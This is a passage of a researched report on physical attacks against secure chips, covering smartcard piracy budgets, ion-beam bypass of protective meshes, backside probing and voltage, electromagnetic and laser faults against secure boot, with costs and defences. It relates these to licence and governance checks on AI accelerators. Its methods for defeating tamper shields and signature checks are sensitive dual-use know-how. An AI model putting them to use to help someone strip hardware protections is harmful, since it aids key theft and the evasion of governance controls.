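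The cases therefore establish that a commercial laboratory opened a rival's card, but not that it supplied pirates. They also show that there were few specialists and that they changed employers easily. Tarnovsky went from repairing pirate cards to a job at NDS, which paid him through other companies for his first four years to hide the connection from pirates. He became better known in 2010 for opening an Infineon security chip. By the time of the trial, NagraStar was paying Ereiser, the Canadian dealer, to set up an anti-piracy laboratory, according to Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates’ Booty*.

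The companies could also pay well. Tarnovsky told Wired that he started at NDS on $65,000 a year and was earning about $245,000 in salary and bonuses when it fired him in 2007. His final pay was nearly five times the $50,000 that Canadian dealers had raised for a single job.

### One pirate's budget

The most detailed criminal budget comes from a prosecution in San Diego. Jung Kwak's company, Viewtech, sold satellite receivers that customers could load with pirate software. The software imitated a Dish card inside the receiver, so Viewtech did not need to sell forged cards. The company sold at least 1,074,493 receivers between September 2005 and January 2009, and paid Kwak more than $15 million in 2007 and 2008, according to *Echostar Satellite LLC et al v. ViewTech Inc et al* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2011).

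Sales fell sharply after Dish announced a new card, Nagra 3, in 2007. Kwak and two associates then recruited a third party to break it. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California (2010), they admitted giving or offering a specialised microscope, $20,000 in cash for photographs of a dissected card, and a $250,000 reward for the contents of its memory. Ars Technica's *FBI charges satellite descramblers under DMCA* puts the microscope's price at $8,500.

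The documented spending was $28,500, and the reward would have brought the total to less than two per cent of what Kwak had received in two years. Prosecutors did not claim that anyone delivered the memory contents. Kwak was offering a specialist a single payment, due only on success, for work that risked prison. The payment was barely more than NDS had been paying Tarnovsky each year for legal work. Kwak went to prison for 18 months, and the civil court ordered him and his company to pay $214.9 million, or $200 for each receiver.

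### Whether criminals still pay for it

Satellite piracy had already declined greatly by 2008, according to Wired. Pirates can also get programmes without attacking the chip. VideoCrypt's control words amounted to only 24 bits a second, so someone with one legitimate card could send them to many other decoders over a slow connection, which pirates call card sharing. Others copy the programmes and distribute them online. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that a federal jury in Nevada convicted five people in June 2024 over one of the largest illegal television streaming services.

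One prosecution is not enough to conclude that pirates in general have given up attacking chips, and there is little public evidence either way from 2025 or 2026. A pirate who bought a successful attack would have every reason to keep quiet, and Kwak's budget is known only because the FBI caught him. Still, it would make little sense for a television pirate to pay for months of laboratory work when a single subscription provides the same programmes. Invasive work would remain attractive where copying something valuable requires extracting a secret first.

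The figures suggest a simple test for whether a criminal will buy an attack. If F is the first-time cost, s the chance of success, n the number of copies sold before the defender changes the system, and m the profit on each copy, then the attack is worth buying when

F < s × n × m

At $50,000 an attack and $200 a card, the Canadian dealers needed to sell 250 copies to break even if success was certain, or 1,000 if the chance was one in four, ignoring the cost of blank cards. Witnesses at the EchoStar trial estimated that between 100,000 and 165,000 forged cards reached the market after the instructions appeared online in December 2000. If each card's secret had worked only for its own subscriber, a $50,000 attack would have saved one household the price of a subscription. Criminals will spend up to what one secret earns them, which depends mostly on how many devices share it and for how long.

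## The Infineon security chip of 2010 and the bypass of protective meshes

By 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, the former NDS engineer, ran his own consultancy, Flylogic Engineering. On 2 February he told the Black Hat security conference near Washington how he had opened a chip far better protected than the pay-television cards of the 1990s and read its data while it ran. The chip belonged to the SLE 66 family made by the German company Infineon, which also based its Trusted Platform Module (TPM) on this family. A TPM is a security chip on a computer's main board that can hold the keys to an encrypted disk. CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* cited an estimate that as many as 100 million computers contained a TPM, counting all manufacturers.

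### The defences

Six months earlier, Tarnovsky had rated most smartcard chips of this generation "quite secure" in *What The Hell Is Inside There?* (2009). Older Infineon cards were easy to probe, but the newer ones had features smaller than 250 nanometres and mostly needed ion-beam edits before a needle could reach anything useful.

The outermost defence was an active shield, a mesh of fine wires over the circuit. Wang, Forte and colleagues (2017), in *Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits*, explain how such a shield detects a cut. A generator sends a pattern of ones and zeros through the wires of the top metal layer and a copy through wires lower down, and a comparator compares the two. If a hole has cut a shield wire, the upper pattern arrives wrong and the comparator triggers an alarm, which makes the chip erase its secrets or stop producing them.

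The pattern works best if nobody can predict it. In 2005 Infineon advertised the shield on its TPM as a continuous stream of random data over the chip's surface. A severed wire that always reads as zero still matches a random bit half the time, so the chance that it escapes detection after k comparisons is 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in four billion after 32. A chip that compares one bit per clock cycle at 33 megahertz, the top speed Tarnovsky gives for such cards, makes 32 comparisons in about a microsecond.

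Other sensors on the die measure the conditions in which the chip runs. A light sensor is a small photodiode that produces a current when light reaches it. The inside of an intact package is dark, so a current means somebody has opened it. Wang and colleagues describe light sensors as dated and not particularly effective. A voltage sensor compares the supply with a reference generated on the chip and forces a reset if the supply leaves the permitted range. A frequency sensor does the same for the clock, because a slowed clock gives an attacker more time to read each signal, and a sudden fast pulse can make the processor skip a step. All of these sensors need power, so they cannot protect an unpowered chip while an attacker strips and photographs it.

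The chip also encrypted its memories, so an attacker who put needles on the memory bus, as the pay-television pirates did, would have recorded only encrypted data. But the processor could execute only decrypted instructions, so a stretch of bus somewhere near the core had to carry them unencrypted.

### The order of the work

Tarnovsky bought chips in bulk for pennies apiece so that he could afford to ruin them, according to GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip*. He stripped some layer by layer, photographed each layer with optical and electron microscopes, and stacked the pictures in Photoshop. He could then see what lay beneath the surface of an intact chip and plan where to go in and how to deal with the mesh above.

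Tarnovsky then moved on to chips that had to keep working. He used a focused ion beam to rewire parts of the mesh and open holes 3 micrometres across, and put fine needles on the bus near the core. In *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor*, Tarnovsky (2010) describes finding this "clear" bus as a main step in attacking any modern smartcard chip. He also warns that such processors run on their own internal clock, so an attacker cannot slow them down from outside and has only the reset to align one recording with the next.

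After getting needles onto the bus, Tarnovsky still had to deal with software traps that reacted to irregular behaviour. He told reporters that the chip was "like a ticking time bomb". The last step in his slides is to disturb the processor briefly so that it outputs its own code and data.

He told GCN that he had read almost all the code from a TPM chip, along with data from licensing chips of the kind used in Microsoft's Xbox 360 console. *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) reports his claim that he did this without triggering the chip's defences or disabling it. He also said he still had questions about how the chip worked, so he did not need to understand the whole design to extract its contents.

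### How a circuit edit gets past a mesh

An active shield checks that the pattern sent into a wire comes out at the other end, but not which route the signal took. Suppose a shield wire runs back and forth across the chip and one of its loops lies over the target. The operator can deposit a strip of metal that joins the two ends of the loop, so that the signal can travel along the strip instead. The operator can then cut through the loop and drill to the wires beneath it, and the comparator will still receive the correct pattern.

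Sending random data through the mesh does not stop an attacker from shortening a wire, because the chip's own data still flows through the shortened wire. Randomness does help against an attacker who wants to replace the pattern. Wang and colleagues describe how an attacker who has worked out a simple pattern generator can feed identical patterns into the comparator from outside the chip, which disables the whole shield. A cryptographically secure generator can prevent this, but it takes up a lot of area.

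Wang and colleagues list further weaknesses. Wires on the top metal layer are wide and far apart, so a fine enough beam can drill a hole without completely severing any of them. A beam can also cut the connection that carries the alarm, so that the chip does not respond when the shield detects damage. Some manufacturers scramble the wires or avoid repeating patterns in the mesh to make the target harder to find from above, but according to Wang and colleagues, attackers have got past these measures too.

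### Time and money

GCN, CBS News and *Hacker extracts crypto key from TPM* (2010) report that the work took one specialist about six months, while Wilson gives about nine.

The reports disagree more seriously about what $200,000 refers to. GCN says it is the commercial price of the reverse engineering. *Hacker extracts crypto key from TPM* and IEEE Spectrum say it is the price of the laboratory equipment, and IEEE Spectrum adds "alone". LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference* puts the microscope at around $70,000. Tarnovsky told Wilson that machine time cost $350 an hour. At that rate, $200,000 buys about 570 hours, or 14 working weeks, with nothing left for his labour. Either way, the sum is believable as an order of magnitude, but an organisation that had to buy the equipment and pay the specialist would spend more.

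Repeating the attack was much cheaper. Tarnovsky told GCN that he could now reach a chip's core and data in six or seven hours, and *Hacker extracts crypto key from TPM* says that the Xbox 360 licence key took him six hours more. If he had rented the machine for seven hours, each further chip would have cost about $2,450, roughly one-eightieth of the $200,000. With no failures, ten chips would cost $224,500 in total and a thousand about $2.65 million.

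Some attempts would have failed, but none of the reports gives a success rate. Tarnovsky said only that he went through many chips and needles. Failures hardly matter when chips cost pennies and any chip will do, but they matter a great deal when the target is the TPM from one particular stolen laptop, because a slip destroys the only copy of the key.

It is uncertain how long anyone else would need to develop the attack. Tarnovsky said that it took him so long mainly because he was learning how to do it, and that it is "not incredibly hard" once you know. His next chip of this kind should have taken less time. But he had also been attacking smartcards professionally for about a decade, and few people could have matched his six or nine months on a first attempt.

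### Infineon's reply

Tarnovsky said Infineon first told him the attack was impossible, then stopped answering once he sent video and code. Peter Laackmann, who worked on chip card security at Infineon, denied that the company had ruled such attacks out. He said its own researchers had apparently succeeded with one some time before, while evaluating the product. He also called the chip family obsolete and said the processor Tarnovsky cracked was meant only for smartcards, which conflicts with Tarnovsky's claim to have read a TPM. Tarnovsky maintained that the technique would work on every Infineon chip based on the same design.

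If Laackmann was right, a well-equipped laboratory had already carried out the attack in private before the first public success, and the public learned of this only because an outsider repeated the work. IEEE Spectrum's Robert Charette guessed, without offering evidence, that government security agencies had done the same or soon would. The manufacturer's own history makes his guess more plausible.

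Joerg Borchert, vice president of Infineon's chip card and security division, instead made an economic argument, telling CBS News that the risk was manageable because "you are just attacking one computer". That is reasonable for a TPM, whose keys open a single machine. But Tarnovsky pointed out that the same family protected satellite television and Xbox accessories, where one extracted secret can serve many devices. A thousand sales at the $200 that Canadian dealers had charged for a pirate card would have covered the $200,000.

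The chip's official approvals had not ruled out the attack either. Two months before the talk, Electronic Specifier's *Infineon's TPM security chips are first to receive global TCG and Common* carried Infineon's announcement that its TPM had British government approval and a certificate under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing product security. The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the TPM standard, replied to Tarnovsky that it had never claimed a physical attack was impossible given enough time, equipment, know-how and money.

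### Removing the unencrypted bus

In June 2010 Infineon (2010) announced that the German Federal Office for Information Security had certified a new chip family, the SLE 78. Its processor computes on encrypted data, and the memories, caches and buses are encrypted as well, so the stretch of bus that Tarnovsky had tapped would yield no readable data. Two processors continuously check each other, and the chip stops if their results differ. Infineon can hardly have designed this in response to Tarnovsky's attack, since the certification tests alone took several months.

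This protects the secret even after the mesh has failed, which no improvement to the mesh could do. Infineon still uses the approach. Electronica Azi's *10 billion chips with Integrity Guard delivered*, published more than 15 years after the first SLE 78 chips, reports that Infineon has delivered well over 10 billion controllers with this architecture and is adding a 28-nanometre generation. That shows how widely customers have adopted the design, but it is little evidence of how long the design would withstand someone with Tarnovsky's skill and an ion beam. The description of its strengths comes from the manufacturer.

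### Attacks from the back of the die

A mesh in the top metal layer covers only the front of the die. In *Breaking and entering through the silicon*, Helfmeier, Nedospasov, Tarnovsky and colleagues (2013) went in through the back. According to iTnews' *Ion beam used to wiretap secure chips*, they polished the back of a chip until the silicon was 30 micrometres thick and used an infrared camera to find the part of the circuit doing the encryption. They then cut trenches about 2 micrometres deep with an ion beam and placed probes in them.

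The experiment showed that probes could enter a chip from the back, but the chip was a low-security Atmel part common in TiVo video recorders, not a strongly defended one. The researchers believed that the technique would also work on highly secure chips with more expensive equipment, and that only well-funded laboratories could realistically use it.

In *Security of the IC Backside*, Nedospasov argued that manufacturers had made the back of the chip attractive to attackers by burying sensitive signals under many layers of metal. From behind, an attacker could once again change fuses or probe single transistors with comparatively little effort, and chip makers could do little about it at the time. Some attacks from the back use only infrared light and need no hole. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, in *Is Backside the New Backdoor in Modern SoCs?*, hold that optical methods easily bypass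 on-chip countermeasures. Researchers later read the fuses of the RP2350 microcontroller with the power off, which a shield does not prevent.

Laackmann and Marcus Janke led Infineon's internal hacking group, whose tasks included working out how amateurs could reproduce expensive attacks. In 2013, in *25 Jahre Chipkarten-Angriffe*, they told a hacker audience that ion beams could get round conventional shields from the front or the back and could edit 22-nanometre chips with ten metal layers. Professional probing stations could put needles, typically five at once, directly on chips below 65 nanometres, far below the limit that Skorobogatov had given for needles. They also drew up a bingo card of manufacturers' claims that buyers should distrust, including "Attacks are impossible" and the assurance that attacks fail because a chip uses the smallest technology nodes.

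### Detectors that sense the needle

In 2017 Wang and colleagues knew of no method that dealt adequately with probing from the back. The closest they found was the Probe Attempt Detector (PAD), which measures the sensitive wires themselves. A needle touching a wire adds capacitance, so the wire takes longer to switch between zero and one. The switching time is roughly proportional to R × C, where R is the resistance driving the wire and C its capacitance, so a probe that adds ΔC causes a delay roughly proportional to R × ΔC. This delay appears whichever side the needle comes from, so the detector is useful against electrical probing through the back, but it can't detect an attacker who only collects light.

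A PAD takes less area than an active shield, but its measurements are less reliable because chips vary in manufacturing, and increasingly so as features shrink. A threshold strict enough to catch a light touch would also produce false alarms. An attacker can also avoid the protected wires and reconstruct their signals from neighbouring ones, and protecting every wire that could reveal the secret would use up the saving in area. Of two later detectors, LAPD was designed for a smaller area and CaLIAD for calibration. In *iPROBE*, Gao, Rahman and colleagues still judge existing shields and sensors to be either prohibitively expensive or unreliable.

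Another approach leaves the wires accessible and makes each one useless by itself. A t-private circuit replaces a secret bit x with t random bits r₁ to rₜ and one further bit

rₜ₊₁ = x ⊕ r₁ ⊕ … ⊕ rₜ

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. An attacker needs all t + 1 bits from the same clock cycle, since any t of them reveal nothing about x. Even the weakest version, t = 1, replaces one AND gate with four AND gates and four XOR gates, and it forces the attacker to use only two probes at once. Infineon's hacking group typically used five. Wang and colleagues add that an ion beam can build as many contacts as the attacker wants, which undermines the assumption that probes are scarce.

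### Shields designed with ion beams in mind

A conventional shield takes up at least one whole metal layer, and the top layer is a poor place for it because the wires there are coarse. Gao and colleagues mention one commercial design that lays a random plane of metal over only the sensitive areas of a chip, but they report no test of its strength. Their own design puts the shield deeper in the chip, where wires are finer and closer together.

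In *iPROBE V2*, Gao, Wang and colleagues gather the gates that handle a secret into one compact block and run some of the chip's ordinary signal wires over and under it. Comparators check these wires against copies, as in an active shield. The team measures the shield's strength by the highest aspect ratio (the depth of a hole divided by its width) at which a hole drilled by an ion beam still has to cut at least one shield wire. A beam with a ratio of 8 can drill a hole 4 micrometres deep and only half a micrometre wide, and a narrow hole is more likely to pass between the wires.

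They tested the idea on a computer layout of an encryption block in a generic 32-nanometre technology. The table gives the overhead compared with the unprotected block.

| Design | Area | Timing | Power | Wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield above the block | 0.74% | 0.36% | 2.79% | 11.60% |
| Shields above and below | 1.86% | 0.56% | 7.18% | 23.69% |

Neither design left any area exposed to attack from the front by beams with a low aspect ratio, but the exposed area grew as the ratio rose towards 10. The shield underneath cut the area exposed to attack from the back by nearly 80 per cent.

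Adding a shield for the back of the chip weakened the upper shield, which protects the front. With both in place, the wiring became so congested that the team had to move the upper shield from the sixth metal layer to the eighth. For a target wire on the third layer, this lowered the aspect ratio the shield could withstand from 5.42 to 3.19.

These results are calculated, and nobody in the study built or attacked the chip. The team assumed a strong attacker who knows the entire layout, which is the right assumption after a case like Tarnovsky's. But they calculated only whether a drilled hole would sever a shield wire. Their measure does not cover an attacker who bridges the wire before cutting it, as Tarnovsky did, and the study leaves out optical probing.

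The overhead figures apply to one block of about 10,700 gates. Shielding a block of that size would add almost nothing to an AI accelerator with tens of billions of transistors. The designer would still have to decide what to put inside it. A shielded block could protect a signing key from probing needles, but a wire has to carry the result of a licence check out of the block to the circuits that the check controls. An attacker who wants to defeat the check can target that wire instead of the key.

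## Laser and electromagnetic faults against secure boot

An attacker may not have to touch that wire. If the licence check is in the chip's firmware, the software the chip loads when it starts, the attacker can try to install firmware without the check. Secure boot is meant to prevent this.

Secure boot is a chain of signature checks. The first program to run is in boot ROM, which the manufacturer fixes in the silicon and nobody can change later. It loads the next program from ordinary storage, verifies the manufacturer's digital signature on it, and starts it only if the signature is valid. Each program does the same for the next until the whole system is running.

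*EM-Fault It Yourself* (Kühnapfel, Buhren and colleagues, 2022) describes how the secure boot chain begins in AMD processors. A small security processor on the same die starts before the main cores. Its boot ROM loads AMD's public key from a memory chip on the mainboard, computes a hash of the key (a short fingerprint), and compares the hash with a value fixed in the silicon. An attacker can easily rewrite the memory chip but cannot find another key with the same hash. But if the processor continues after a failed comparison, it uses the attacker's key instead of AMD's, and the attacker can sign all the later firmware.

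After comparing the hashes, the program uses a branch instruction, which sends the processor to one place if they match and to another if they don't. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* that if the processor skips the branch to the failure routine, it continues into the code for a valid signature. An attacker can therefore get past the check by making the processor get one instruction wrong at the right moment, without breaking the cryptography.

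### Three ways to disturb a circuit

A processor works in steps set by a clock. Between two ticks, signals pass through a series of gates, and at the next tick registers store the result. The gates slow down when the supply voltage falls. Their delay t follows roughly

t ∝ V / (V − V_T)^α

where V is the supply voltage, V_T the voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct, and α about 1.3 in modern chips. If V_T is 0.35 volts, a dip from 0.9 to 0.6 volts nearly doubles the delay. Any signal that normally needs more than about half the time between ticks then arrives too late, and the register stores a wrong value. If that value was an instruction or the result of a comparison, the processor may take the wrong branch. A voltage dip reaches everything on the same supply line, so the attacker can choose the moment but not the place.

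An electromagnetic pulse is more local. The attacker discharges a capacitor through a small coil held just above the chip. The changing magnetic field induces a voltage in loops of the chip's wiring,

E = −dΦ/dt

where Φ is the magnetic flux through the loop, so a fast change matters as much as a strong field. The pulse mostly affects an area of a few millimetres under the coil. It passes through a plastic package but not through a metal lid.

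A laser can hit an area a few micrometres wide. Infrared light enters through the back of the die and frees electrons near the transistors. Current then briefly flows through a transistor that should be off, which can flip a signal.

### AMD's security processor

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on the key comparison in three generations of AMD's Epyc server processors. Cloud customers use these chips' SEV feature to encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud operator cannot read it. Each chip also holds an endorsement key, which it uses to sign reports assuring the customer that the machine is genuine.

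The mainboard powers the security processor through a voltage regulator that is controlled over a small set of wires. The team soldered two wires to this connection so that a microcontroller could send a command for a brief voltage dip during the comparison. If the attempt failed, the microcontroller reset the chip and tried again, making just over 1,100 attempts an hour.

The first success on each processor took less than six hours. After tuning, about one attempt in 500 to 800 worked. The team reports average waits of 13.5 to 46.5 minutes, although the success rates alone would give 27 to 41 minutes. It warns that the waiting times are rough because the successes came unevenly.

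The attack let the team run its own code on the security processor and extract the endorsement keys. An attacker can therefore buy an Epyc processor, take its key and forge reports about a computer they have never touched. Buhren and colleagues concluded that customers could no longer trust these reports from any of the three generations. *faulTPM* (2023) repeated the voltage attack on consumer laptops with readily available parts and without soldering.

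Kühnapfel and colleagues then tried electromagnetic pulses on a desktop AMD processor and repeated the voltage attack on the same chip for comparison. The voltage attack succeeded in 98 of 20,000 attempts (0.49 per cent), and the electromagnetic one in 2,206 of 10,000 (22 per cent). Each attempt took just under four seconds, so the average wait for a success was about 14 minutes with the voltage attack and 18 seconds with the electromagnetic one.

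To get the better rate, the team first had to remove the chip's metal heat spreader and clean off the solder beneath it, because both block the pulse. The team then scanned the whole chip repeatedly, at about 25 hours per scan, and found no effect until it also lowered the supply voltage. The electromagnetic attack therefore also needed most of the equipment used for the voltage attack.

### Boot ROMs from Nvidia and MediaTek

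Using only cheap equipment, Bittner and colleagues attacked Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip used in Tesla's driver-assistance system and Mercedes infotainment units. Nvidia had built in a hidden bootloader for factory testing and disabled it with fuses in the chips it shipped. The team re-enabled it with a voltage dip, which let them run their own code with the highest privileges and copy out the boot ROM and keys for decrypting later boot stages.

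Nvidia reproduced the attack, confirmed that faults affect this chip and earlier ones, and said that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the researcher Amber Katze has since announced a complete break of the X2's secure boot that requires only access to a device's USB port.

The X2 dates from 2016, but newer manufacturing processes do not seem to protect a chip by themselves. *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025), from Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, describes an electromagnetic attack on the MediaTek Dimensity 7300. This phone processor is built on a 4-nanometre process, a generation close to that of many AI accelerators.

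The phone chip's boot ROM has a service mode with commands to read and write memory, restricted to a short list of permitted addresses. The team tried to make the chip skip the address check, but one pulse instead caused it to output its entire boot ROM and the contents of its working memory. From this output the team worked out what to overwrite, and a few days later it took full control by inducing a fault in the write command. Between 0.1 and 1 per cent of attempts succeed. An attacker can make about one attempt a second, so success takes between 2 and 17 minutes on average. The project ran from February to early May 2025.

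MediaTek replied that such attacks were out of scope because it designed the chip for consumer products, not for finance or dedicated security modules. Ledger has a commercial interest in showing that phones are a poor place to store keys, but MediaTek did not dispute the result.

The accidental copy of the boot ROM also shows how hard it is to predict the effect of a pulse on a complex chip. Trouchkine, Bukasa and colleagues (2019), in *Electromagnetic fault injection against a System-on-Chip, toward new micro-architectural fault models*, found that faults on such a chip differed radically from those on simple microcontrollers and could disturb the caches or the memory management unit separately.

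*Fault injection attacks on the Snapdragon 845*, by it4sec, describes a failed attempt to defeat the secure boot of a Qualcomm phone processor. Researchers have less reason to publish failures, so the published cases probably make fault attacks look more reliable than they are.

### Lasers against chips built to resist them

Secure elements are chips designed to keep secrets from someone holding the device. Tropic Square's TROPIC01 is unusual because most of its design is public. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes how the laboratory read the published code that checks firmware signatures and noticed that a few instructions at the end decided the outcome. The laboratory opened the chip's package from the back and fired a laser while those instructions ran.

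The attacker needs one fault to load modified firmware into the chip and another to make the chip accept it at startup. The two faults together took about an hour on average. The project began on 23 December 2025 and succeeded on 26 January 2026. The attack still worked when the team switched on the chip's laser detectors, though at fewer positions. Some faults did not set off an alarm.

Even with its own firmware running, the team could not immediately get the chip's best-protected secrets, because the main processor cannot read the memory that holds them. The team spent a month trying to get past this barrier with more laser faults and failed. Tropic Square then found a way past it in its own analysis, and Ledger Donjon, knowing that one existed, found one too. Both methods work only if modified firmware is already running.

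Tropic Square promptly acknowledged the flaw and suggested switching off the mode in which the chip accepts updates. It sent five chips with that mode off for testing. The team used an extra fault to force them back into update mode, succeeding nearly 90 per cent of the time. The full attack could still be completed in under an hour. Both companies agreed to publish in June 2026.

The other laser attack was on a payment-card-sized wallet made by Tangem, a competitor of Ledger. Its Samsung chip is certified to EAL6+, one of the higher grades in the Common Criteria scheme. According to Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack*, a single pulse made the card skip its check on whether it may accept a new password without the old one. Whoever holds the card can then spend the money. Developing the attack took a long time on equipment worth about $250,000. Repeating it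 takes about two hours a card, and it worked on every card in the final tests.

The team reported the flaw to Tangem in February 2026. Tangem cannot fix cards already sold because the cards cannot receive firmware updates. In *Our Response to Ledger Donjon's Latest Report*, Tangem's Stepan Nilov objected that the report left out key details and stressed that the attack requires possession of the card, invasive preparation, a laser and expertise. Ledger Donjon had listed the same requirements, so the two companies disagree mainly about how much the result should worry customers.

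### What the equipment costs

Kühnapfel and colleagues published a parts list for their electromagnetic setup that totals €6,905. The pulse generator and the set of motorised stages that positions the coil cost about €3,000 each, and the microcontroller that controls the supply voltage costs €25. A comparable commercial setup costs more than €20,000.

Lasers used to be much more expensive, and NetSPI's *Pew Pew, Precisely* argues that chip makers neglected laser attacks because they assumed that only governments and large companies could afford the equipment. Two of the consultancy's researchers, Sam Beaumont and Larry Trowell, therefore designed the RayV Lite, an open-source laser rig that uses 3D printing, a laser pen and a Raspberry Pi computer. They presented it at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Tom's Hardware put the cost at $500 or less and credited a discovery at Royal Holloway,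 University of London, that a weak laser fired for longer can work as well as a strong one fired briefly. According to TechSpot, Beaumont told Wired that the method was cheaper but not new.

Fraktal has since built another cheap rig, which can also burn away the package to expose the die, according to *Fraktal's Open Source Laser Fault Injection Rig Has a Surprise Second Use*. The attacker then doesn't need acids or grinding tools.

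A longer pulse overlaps more of the program's steps, which should make it harder to disturb just one. A $500 rig therefore can't replace the $250,000 laboratory that Ledger Donjon used on a certified chip, but a hobbyist can now learn the technique and use it on weakly protected targets.

| Method | Area affected | Preparation | Equipment | Main risk to the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage dip | Everything on one supply line | Connect to the power supply on the board | Tens of euros for basic parts | Usually only a crash |
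| Electromagnetic pulse | A few millimetres | Remove any metal lid | About €7,000 in parts, over €20,000 commercially | Damage while removing the lid |
| Laser | A few micrometres | Expose the back of the die | $500 to $250,000 | A cracked die, or a chip that disables itself |

Most of the damage from a laser attack comes from preparing the device. The wallet maker Coinkite says that to attack the secure memory in one of its products, Ledger Donjon had to break open the welded case, unsolder the chip, remove its plastic and grind down the silicon. On the TROPIC01, the team skipped the grinding but still chipped a corner off one die.

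### What the defences achieve

Repeating a check is the cheapest defence. If each fault succeeds with probability p and the attacker has to defeat k independent checks in the same run, the attacker succeeds with probability pᵏ. At one attempt a second and p = 1 per cent, this takes on average less than two minutes for one check, nearly three hours for two and more than eleven days for three.

The calculation changes if a successful fault has a lasting effect. On the TROPIC01, the modified firmware stays in the chip's storage after the update check fails to stop it, so the attacker can then concentrate on the check at startup. The average number of attempts is

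1/p₁ + 1/p₂ instead of 1/(p₁ × p₂)

If two faults each succeed 1 per cent of the time, an attacker needs about 200 attempts on average to achieve them one at a time, instead of 10,000 to achieve both in the same attempt. An extra check also adds little protection if the fault that defeats it succeeds nine times in ten, as happened with Tropic Square's fix.

Microchip's secure memories provide the longest record of attacks on repeated checks. In *Black-Box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory* (2020), Olivier Hériveaux of Ledger Donjon read a secret from the ATECC508A with a single laser fault. Its successor, the ATECC608A, required an attacker to get past two tests during one command, which he did with two faults in *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections* (2021). Microchip revised the chip again, and *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure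 Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) presents three more vulnerabilities in other commands. All the versions used the same silicon and differed only in the program in ROM. Each revision forced Hériveaux to find a new, harder attack, but none kept Ledger Donjon out for much more than a year.

Random delays make it harder to hit the right instruction. If the instruction can fall at any of N equally likely moments and the pulse covers only one, the chance of success drops by a factor of N. Microsoft's Xbox One combined random delays with memory protection, doubled signatures and disabled debugging connections. Its boot ROM withstood public attacks for about 12 years, until Markus Gaasedelen presented a voltage attack in 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that he needed two faults in one run, each with a success rate of about 1 per cent, so roughly one attempt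 in 10,000 worked. Finding reliable settings took millions of runs.

Nobody knows how much of the 12 years was due to the delays. A delay hides an instruction only if the attacker cannot tell when the delay ends, so Gaasedelen partly overcame the delays by using the chip's power consumption and other signals to follow the program's progress.

Detectors work best against the kind of fault they were built for. The ATECC508A had sensors for voltage glitches and a metal shield but no protection against lasers, so Hériveaux was able to break into it with one. Buhren and colleagues consider an Nvidia patent promising, in which circuits on separate power supplies monitor each other's voltage, but they expect that some dips would still go undetected. They also argue that moving the voltage regulator onto the chip is not a complete solution, because an attacker can switch to electromagnetic pulses.

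A chip's response to a detected fault matters as much as the detector. The Samsung chip in the Tangem card seems to count faults in permanent memory, and cards permanently stopped working after roughly 256 faults. Early in the project, this happened within minutes. The team then learned to cut the power as soon as the chip began to record a fault, which made a card last more than a day. A counter like this would be a strong deterrent on an expensive accelerator, but it would have the same false-alarm problem as other tamper responses.

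A designer can also limit what an attacker gains from a successful fault. Buhren and colleagues propose deriving a chip's signing keys from a hash of the firmware it is running. An attacker who forces the chip to run modified firmware then gets a different key, which no customer will accept. The disadvantage is that every legitimate update also changes the key. The scheme would protect a chip's signed reports about itself, but it would not stop an owner from running firmware with the licence check removed.

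Coinkite instead divides the master secret of its Mk4 wallet among several chips. In *DeepCover DS28C36*, Abdellatif and Hériveaux used two laser faults to defeat one of the wallet's security chips. Coinkite replied in *Donjon Faults SE2 on Mk4* that the master secret was still safe, because recovering it requires breaking three chips from different vendors.

### Why the chip keeps working

Unlike a circuit edit, a fault usually lasts only a tiny fraction of a second and leaves the circuit unchanged. If an attempt fails, the attacker restarts the chip and tries again, so a success rate of one in a thousand can be good enough. After a successful attempt, the chip still runs at full speed, which matters to an owner who wants to use an AI accelerator for years after removing its restrictions.

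The drawback for such an owner is having to inject the fault at every startup, because modified firmware on the TROPIC01 fails its signature check each time. With a voltage attack, a device left inside the machine can do this. Buhren and colleagues note that their microcontroller fits in a standard server case and, with minor changes, could run the attack by itself. The server would only take longer to start, and a 46-minute delay would hardly matter to an owner who rarely restarts it.

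Lasers and coils are much less suitable for attacks that must be repeated. In a high-performance processor, the back of the die usually faces the cooler, so a laser or coil would have to sit where heat leaves the chip. Lasers and coils are better suited to an attack that has to work only once, such as stealing a signing key or changing a permanent setting. A single fault is enough to change the password on a Tangem card, because the card stores the new password. A governance feature that recorded its approval permanently would have the same weakness. Requiring a fresh licence every month would force the attacker to succeed every month.

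## The RP2350 microcontroller, attacked on several budgets

The attacks described so far had different targets, so it is hard to separate the effect of the attacker's budget from that of the chip's strength. In August 2024 Raspberry Pi, the British maker of low-cost computers, gave attackers a common target by offering a prize to anyone who could read a secret from its new RP2350 microcontroller. By the end of the year several people had done so with inexpensive tools, and a security company had come close with an ion beam. The contest is close to an experiment on how budget affects what attackers can do, but they chose their own methods and the published results cover only those who succeeded.

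### The chip and the rules

A single RP2350 costs $1.10. According to *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, IOActive, 2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip on a 40-nanometre process with eight metal layers, and the die measures about 2.2 by 2.5 millimetres. The chip has two Arm and two RISC-V processor cores, and only two of the four can run at a time. The security features were designed for the Arm cores.

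The RP2350 usually keeps its firmware in a separate flash chip, which anyone can copy, so a manufacturer can encrypt the firmware. At startup, the microcontroller checks the signature on a small unencrypted program, which reads the decryption key from antifuses on the die and decrypts the rest. The key's secrecy therefore depends on the antifuses and the code that controls access to them.

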